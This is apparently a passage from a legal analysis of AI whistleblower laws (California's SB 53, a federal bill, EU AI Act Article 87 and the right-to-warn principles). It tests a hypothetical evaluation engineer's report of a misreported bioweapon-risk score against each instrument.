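| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | None; § 1905 applies to federal officers and employees | None |
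| Whistleblower Directive | National authorities may use them only for proper follow-up | Restricted access, secure transfer and limited storage |
| AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission and others applying the Act must keep them confidential | Cybersecurity measures, and deletion when no longer needed |
| Right-to-warn principles | Principle 3 requires appropriate protection | None |

SB 53 has a security rule for the summaries that large developers submit about risks from internal use of their models. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know, and must protect the reports from unauthorised access. That wording might also cover an employee's report on internal use that the Attorney General forwards to the office, but the Legislature probably had only the companies' summaries in mind, because the rule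 appears next to the one on those summaries. The rule also does not bind the Attorney General.

General law partly fills the gap in the federal bill by requiring agencies to meet federal information-security standards. These standards do not cover a senator's office. Saunders, the right-to-warn signatory, wanted a duty to protect confidential material, but only for the independent organisation he proposed.

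Poor security is most dangerous when a report describes an unrepaired flaw, as the engineer's report about the supplier's account does. An employee in that position should ask the recipient how to deliver the material before sending any of it. This is especially important with California's hotline, because the law describes it as a service for receiving calls and does not explain how to submit a file. AIWI hoped that the AI Office's tool, which has an encrypted inbox, would become a template for the California channel.

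### Secrecy and the public

These duties of secrecy protect companies, but they can keep the public from learning about a danger. SB 53's findings describe whistleblower protections and "public-facing information sharing" as key instruments of transparency, yet the Act exempts every covered employee's report from public-records requests. If the Attorney General received the tester's file and did nothing, the public might never learn of the warning or the inaction.

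Defenders of secrecy can reply that the Attorney General might never receive the file without it. An employee who expects an agency to publish her evidence has reason to send less of it, and companies would have a stronger case against letting her send any. AIWI quotes an anonymous insider at an AI company who wanted a dedicated channel where sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". This is one person's view and concerns permission more than secrecy, but it suggests that clear rules for the recipient could encourage reporting.

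The reply is convincing for the training page and the prompts, which would be of little use to the public and could help a rival or an attacker. It is much less convincing for the conclusion that a company released a model it knew to be dangerous, because an authority can publish that conclusion without the technical detail behind it. Article 78 expressly preserves authorities' power to issue warnings, and the EU's law on public access to documents allows the public interest to override a company's commercial interests. SB 53 has no similar test for employee reports, though the Attorney General could make the allegation public by suing the company for a civil penalty.

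Secrecy is also less troubling when the reporter has another option if the authority fails to act. The EU directive then lets the tester go public, subject to its other conditions. SB 53 would protect a further report to a federal authority, but not one to the press. The Legislature could partly make up for this by requiring the Attorney General to publish the outcome of each serious report, without the technical detail, once the danger had passed.

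Recipients also need enough expertise to know which details are sensitive. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* argues that reporting channels need staff who understand the technical issues, and that SB 53 falls short of the standard the EU's channel sets. An official who cannot tell a harmless test score from a valuable training method may withhold both from the public or forward both to another agency.

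## One report tested under all four instruments

Ruth, her employer and its model are invented. She is an evaluation engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco, where she tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. That duty makes her a covered employee under SB 53. Under its published safety framework, the company treats a model as dangerous if it gives usable answers to more than 20% of a private set of weapons questions, and promises extra safeguards above that threshold. The newest model scored 34%. The company released it in the United States and the EU without the extra safeguards, and stated in its public report that the model is below the threshold.

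The table covers six things Ruth could send and assumes that she sends them in confidence to the proper authority, which is California's Attorney General for SB 53, a federal agency for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the AI Office for Article 87 and a regulator for the right-to-warn principles. It also assumes that the federal bill has been enacted and that her employer has accepted the principles as commitments. The Article 87 column applies to someone employed under EU law. Article 87 would not protect Ruth, who is in San Francisco, against dismissal.

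"Protected" means that, on the better reading, the company may not punish her for including the item. "Uncertain" means that serious readings conflict. The verdicts are analysis, not legal advice.

| Item | SB 53 | Federal bill | Article 87 | Right-to-warn principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of the concern | Protected: the company "has violated" the act | Protected: "failure to appropriately respond" | Protected: "reasonable suspicions" | Protected: "risk-related concerns" |
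| Test report with scores | Protected: "the information discloses" a violation | Protected: "information regarding" the failure | Protected: "necessary for revealing a breach" | Protected: a regulator can keep secrets "appropriately protected" |
| Managers' messages | Protected: "the information discloses" that they knew | Protected: "information regarding" the company's response | Protected: "attempts to conceal such breaches" | Protected: "risk-related concerns" |
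| Test prompts and outputs | Uncertain: the prompts may not meet "discloses" | Protected: "information regarding" the danger | Uncertain: "necessary" | Uncertain: "unnecessarily" |
| Description of the training method | Uncertain: "discloses" | Uncertain: "lawful act" | Unprotected: not "necessary" | Unprotected: "unnecessarily" |
| Copy of the weights | Unprotected: "legitimate, independent reasons" to dismiss her | Unprotected: not a "lawful act" | Unprotected: not "necessary" | Unprotected: "unnecessarily" |

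### Reading the table

The statement, test report and messages have the same result in every column, but for different reasons. Under SB 53, the breach is the public report, because the law bans false statements about both catastrophic risk and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Under the AI Act, the breach is more likely to be the release without adequate safeguards than the wording of the report.

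The federal bill does not count a breach of SB 53 as an AI violation, so Ruth would rely on the company's failure to respond to the danger. SB 53 still helps her, because the federal trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations of state law. If the test report contains a trade secret, the immunity should make sending it a "lawful act", as the federal bill requires.

The messages matter because SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The score alone cannot rule out an honest mistake, such as a colleague copying a figure from an earlier version of the model, but a message showing that a manager saw the 34% result and asked for the older figure could.

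SB 53 protects the prompts and outputs less strongly than the federal bill does. The outputs can disclose the danger, but the prompts are only a list of questions and do not show that the public report is false. SB 53 might protect only the outputs if each item has to qualify on its own, but it would probably protect both if it covers what an official needs to check the score.

Under Article 87, Ruth could usually wait until the AI Office asked for the prompts and outputs. The exception would be if the company claimed that its graders had counted vague answers as usable, because an official would need the outputs to check that claim. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred initial tool. The company could give its own account of the grading in such a dialogue, and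 the office could use Ruth's outputs to test it.

The description of the training method could become evidence in a similar way. Suppose the company says that the 34% came from an early version, which it then retrained to refuse weapons questions. If Ruth's description shows that the retraining left out those questions, it is evidence that the company's statement was false, and she would have a good case under all four instruments. Otherwise, the description has little to do with the violation, and the federal immunity may not cover it.

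To repeat the test, an authority could ask the company for access to the model, and the AI Office has the power to run its own evaluations. This weakens any argument Ruth might make that the weights are the best evidence because they would let an authority repeat the test. Copying the weights would also undermine the security that SB 53 requires large developers to plan for, including against insiders. Even after releasing the model, a company that keeps its weights secret would have a strong reason, independent of her report, to dismiss an employee who copied them.

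### She is not a covered employee

Suppose instead that Ruth measures how quickly models answer, has no responsibility for safety risks and finds the file on a shared drive. Only the SB 53 column changes, because the other three instruments do not depend on her duties.

She must now rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Her statement and the messages remain protected because the false public report gives her a violation of law to report. Protection for the test report is uncertain because its account of the testing method may contain "trade secret information". If the exception covers only actual trade secrets, she can probably still send the score. If it applies more broadly, the company could punish her for disclosing the whole test report. Copying out the score without the method would reduce this risk.

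It is still uncertain whether the prompts and outputs are protected, now because a costly private test set may be a trade secret. The training description loses protection under both the narrow and broad readings of the exception, provided the company punishes her because of it.

Ruth might prefer to report inside the company first. LawAI argues that section 1102.5 should protect any employee who reports a violation through the anonymous process that SB 53 requires, because the process reaches people who can investigate. But Ruth may not have access, since SB 53 requires the company to offer the process only to covered employees. If she could use it, SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors might make her concern harder to ignore. LawAI also warns that nothing expressly bars a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

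### She is a contractor

If Ruth is legally an independent contractor, every SB 53 verdict changes to "unprotected", because both the new section and section 1102.5 cover only employees. But calling her a contractor in the agreement does not settle her status. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business. The code does exempt some professional and business contracts from this presumption.

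The company would reply that the Legislature removed contractors from SB 53 before passing it. That is good evidence that genuine contractors have no protection, but it does not show that a company can remove an employee's protection by calling her a contractor. On this reading, protection for the statement, test report and messages becomes uncertain rather than absent.

The same argument could help a staffing agency worker placed in the developer's office. The National Law Review advises developers to check their service providers' practices and contracts because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers.

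The federal verdicts do not change if the developer pays Ruth directly, since the bill covers independent contractors, but they become uncertain if an agency pays her. The U.S. Senate text defines an employer as someone "who pays any compensation" to the worker in exchange for work, and the developer could argue that only the agency pays her.

The Article 87 verdicts stay the same because the European Union directive covers self-employed people and those who work under contractors or subcontractors, and it counts ending a contract for services early as retaliation. The principles are worded for "current and former employees". Read literally, they give a contractor no commitment to invoke, so every verdict in that column changes to unprotected. A company that wants its commitment to cover contractors would have to say so.

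### The public report was accurate

Now suppose the company published the 34% score and admitted it was above the threshold. Its framework only requires managers to consider such a result before release, which they did. The company also added safeguards that satisfy the AI Act. Ruth still thinks the model is dangerous, but the company has broken no law.

SB 53 still protects her statement and the test report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company's own framework gives her some support, because SB 53 requires it to define thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the model has passed one. But she needs more than that, because something that could pose a risk is not necessarily a substantial danger.

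The outputs matter more than in the original case because they can show that the model's help is expert-level and not already public. Under SB 53, they move from uncertain to protected, while the prompts remain uncertain. The managers' messages become uncertain because the company has admitted the result, so a message showing that managers knew about it reveals no hidden danger. A message in which a manager says the new safeguards do not work would still be protected.

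In the federal column, the statement, test report, messages, prompts and outputs all change from protected to uncertain. The company can argue that publishing the result and adding safeguards was an appropriate response. Without a suspected violation of law, Ruth also loses the immunity that made disclosing a trade secret lawful. If "lawful" excludes disclosures that violate a trade-secret statute, the training description and any other item that contains a secret become unprotected. SB 53 would still protect her job in that situation, but it would not protect her from a trade-secret lawsuit.

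Under Article 87, every verdict changes to "unprotected" if Ruth accepts that the safeguards meet the company's duties. If she reasonably believes they fall short, the original verdicts stand, even if she is wrong. The principles do not require a breach of law, so their verdicts stay the same in either case.

An employee who exposes a false report can also lack a clear violation to point to under SB 53. When SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI imagined a developer that publishes false test results while its model gives effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI thought a whistleblower would probably have no protection under the bill. The enacted law still leaves conventional explosives out of its list of weapons. If Ruth's company had voluntarily set an explosives threshold in its framework, she could argue that it had made a false statement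 about complying with that framework. The company would answer that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a promise about explosives falls outside it. SB 53's protection for her statement, test report and messages would then be uncertain, unless she could point to another law, such as one against deceptive business practices.

### The recipient is an outside evaluator

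If Ruth sends the original file to a private evaluator such as METR, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects the disclosure, because neither lists private organisations as recipients. Section 1102.5 does not protect it either.

The result would be different if Ruth reported to a government evaluator, such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The Center naturally fits SB 53's phrase "a federal authority," so her original verdicts would stand under that law. They would become uncertain under the federal bill, which lists regulatory and law enforcement agencies, because a body that tests models without regulating them may be neither.

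The EU verdicts on the statement, test report and messages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as public disclosure. The directive's recitals include disclosures to civil society organisations, so Ruth could be protected if she met the conditions for going public. But its articles define public disclosure as making information "available in the public domain", and a confidential email to one evaluator does not do that. On this stricter reading, she has no protection because she has neither reported to an authority nor gone public.

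The company could remove the doubt by appointing the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows a third party to do. Ruth's message to that channel would then be an internal report, and the original Article 87 verdicts would apply again.

Of the four instruments, only *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes private evaluators among the ordinary recipients of a report. The verdicts in its column stay the same as long as the evaluator can keep trade secrets safe.

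Ruth may need only an expert opinion on whether her concern is sound. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, which Gitau and colleagues describe as a way for insiders to consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. She could ask whether the grading method is reliable without sending any of the six items. A vague question would give her employer less to object to but get a less useful answer.

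### The recipient is a journalist

With a journalist, every verdict under SB 53 and the federal bill again becomes unprotected. Ruth also loses the trade-secret immunity.

If she had reported to the Attorney General before the leak, SB 53 would still protect that report, but not the leak. The company could say it dismissed her for the leak, and a newspaper story containing the full test report would make that fairly easy to prove.

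Under Article 87, Ruth could rely on the rule for imminent or manifest dangers because the model is already on sale without the promised safeguards. Her statement would then remain protected. Protection for the test report would become uncertain, because readers need the score but perhaps not the whole report. Protection for the messages would also become uncertain, though publishing one in which a manager asks for a false figure would be easier to justify. The prompts and outputs would lose protection, because publishing them would help people misuse the model and isn't necessary to reveal the breach.

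Some EU countries have their own rules protecting people who give information directly to the press. The directive leaves disclosures under those rules to national law, so Ruth might not need to meet the directive's conditions in those countries.

The principles still protect her plain statement and, under Saunders's narrow definition of a trade secret, probably the score. Protection for the rest of the test report and the messages becomes uncertain, because the company may own the copyright in them and its promise not to retaliate over other confidential information applies only "after other processes have failed". The prompts and outputs lose protection because a journalist can explain the danger without them.

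### She works in Berlin

If Ruth has a German contract and works in Berlin, the Article 87 column applies to her directly. The SB 53 verdicts change to "unprotected" because, as LawAI explains, California's Labor Code covers only employees whose contracts are under California law. If her contract chose California law, the SB 53 verdicts would be "uncertain", since a court would have to decide whether the statute covers work done in Germany.

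Ruth would probably be unprotected under the federal bill too, though its text does not limit it to work in the United States. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the similar whistleblower clause in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect an Argentine employee working for subsidiaries in Latin America. Ruth could argue that her case is different if her managers and the test servers were in California. The principles have no territorial limit, so the results under them do not change.

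Germany's whistleblower act, the Bundestag's *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* (2023), protects people who learn of violations through their work, or before starting a job, and report them to the designated offices. A separate law to implement the AI Act, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026. If neither law clearly covered the AI Act breach Ruth reported, it would be uncertain whether her statement, test report and messages were protected, and she would have to rely on Article 87 itself or on an existing category such as product safety.

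German trade-secret law forbids the unauthorised copying of electronic files that contain a secret, but permits acquisition and disclosure that another law allows (WIPO, 2024). The whistleblower act could therefore make it lawful for her to copy the test report. It would not make copying the weights lawful, because she does not need them to reveal the breach.

She might also turn to the works council, an elected body that represents employees. JD Supra's *New German Act for Trade Secrets Protection Now in Effect* lists an exception for secrets that employees disclose to their representatives, if the representatives need the secrets to do their job. A council might need the messages if managers had pressed testers to change their scores, but it would have little use for the prompts.

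The AI Office can help her decide what to send. According to AIWI, the office advises people on whether its channel is appropriate and refers cases outside its remit to national channels. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports in any EU language. Ruth could start with the plain statement in German and add documents if the office asked for them. The request would also help show that the documents were necessary.

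### The file includes classified material

Finally, suppose Ruth is in San Francisco again, and a US government agency wrote some of the weapons questions and classified them. The prompts then contain classified material, and some outputs may reveal it. The original verdicts on her plain statement still hold if it contains nothing classified. The same is true of the messages and the test report if they do not repeat the questions and the score is not classified.

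SB 53 does not protect her disclosure of the classified prompts and outputs if she sends them to California's Attorney General, because federal law restricts who may receive classified information and overrides SB 53. If she sends them to a federal official with the right clearance and a need to see them, whether the disclosure is protected remains uncertain and depends largely on the company's contract with the agency.

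Under the federal bill, the same prompts and outputs lose protection if she sends them to someone with no authority to see them, because that would not be a "lawful act". Protection is uncertain if she uses a channel approved for classified reports. The bill lists every member of Congress as a recipient, but that would not make it lawful to email classified questions to a senator's office. The trade-secret immunity would not help her either, since it does not excuse a violation of secrecy laws.

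Gitau and colleagues cite a separate federal law, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing. If the company tested the model under a federal contract, that law might protect Ruth's report, but it would not permit her to disclose classified questions.

Under Article 87, the classified prompts and outputs lose protection if EU or national law recognises the classification, because the directive's release from liability does not override rules on classified information. They also lose protection under the principles, which do not mention classification. A company's promise not to dismiss her would not stop a prosecutor from charging her.

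If the test report mixes the score with classified questions, Ruth should not try to separate them at home. Taking the file out of the approved system could itself be an offence, even if she later sent only the unclassified pages. She could instead give the Attorney General an unclassified statement naming the report that investigators should request through authorised channels.
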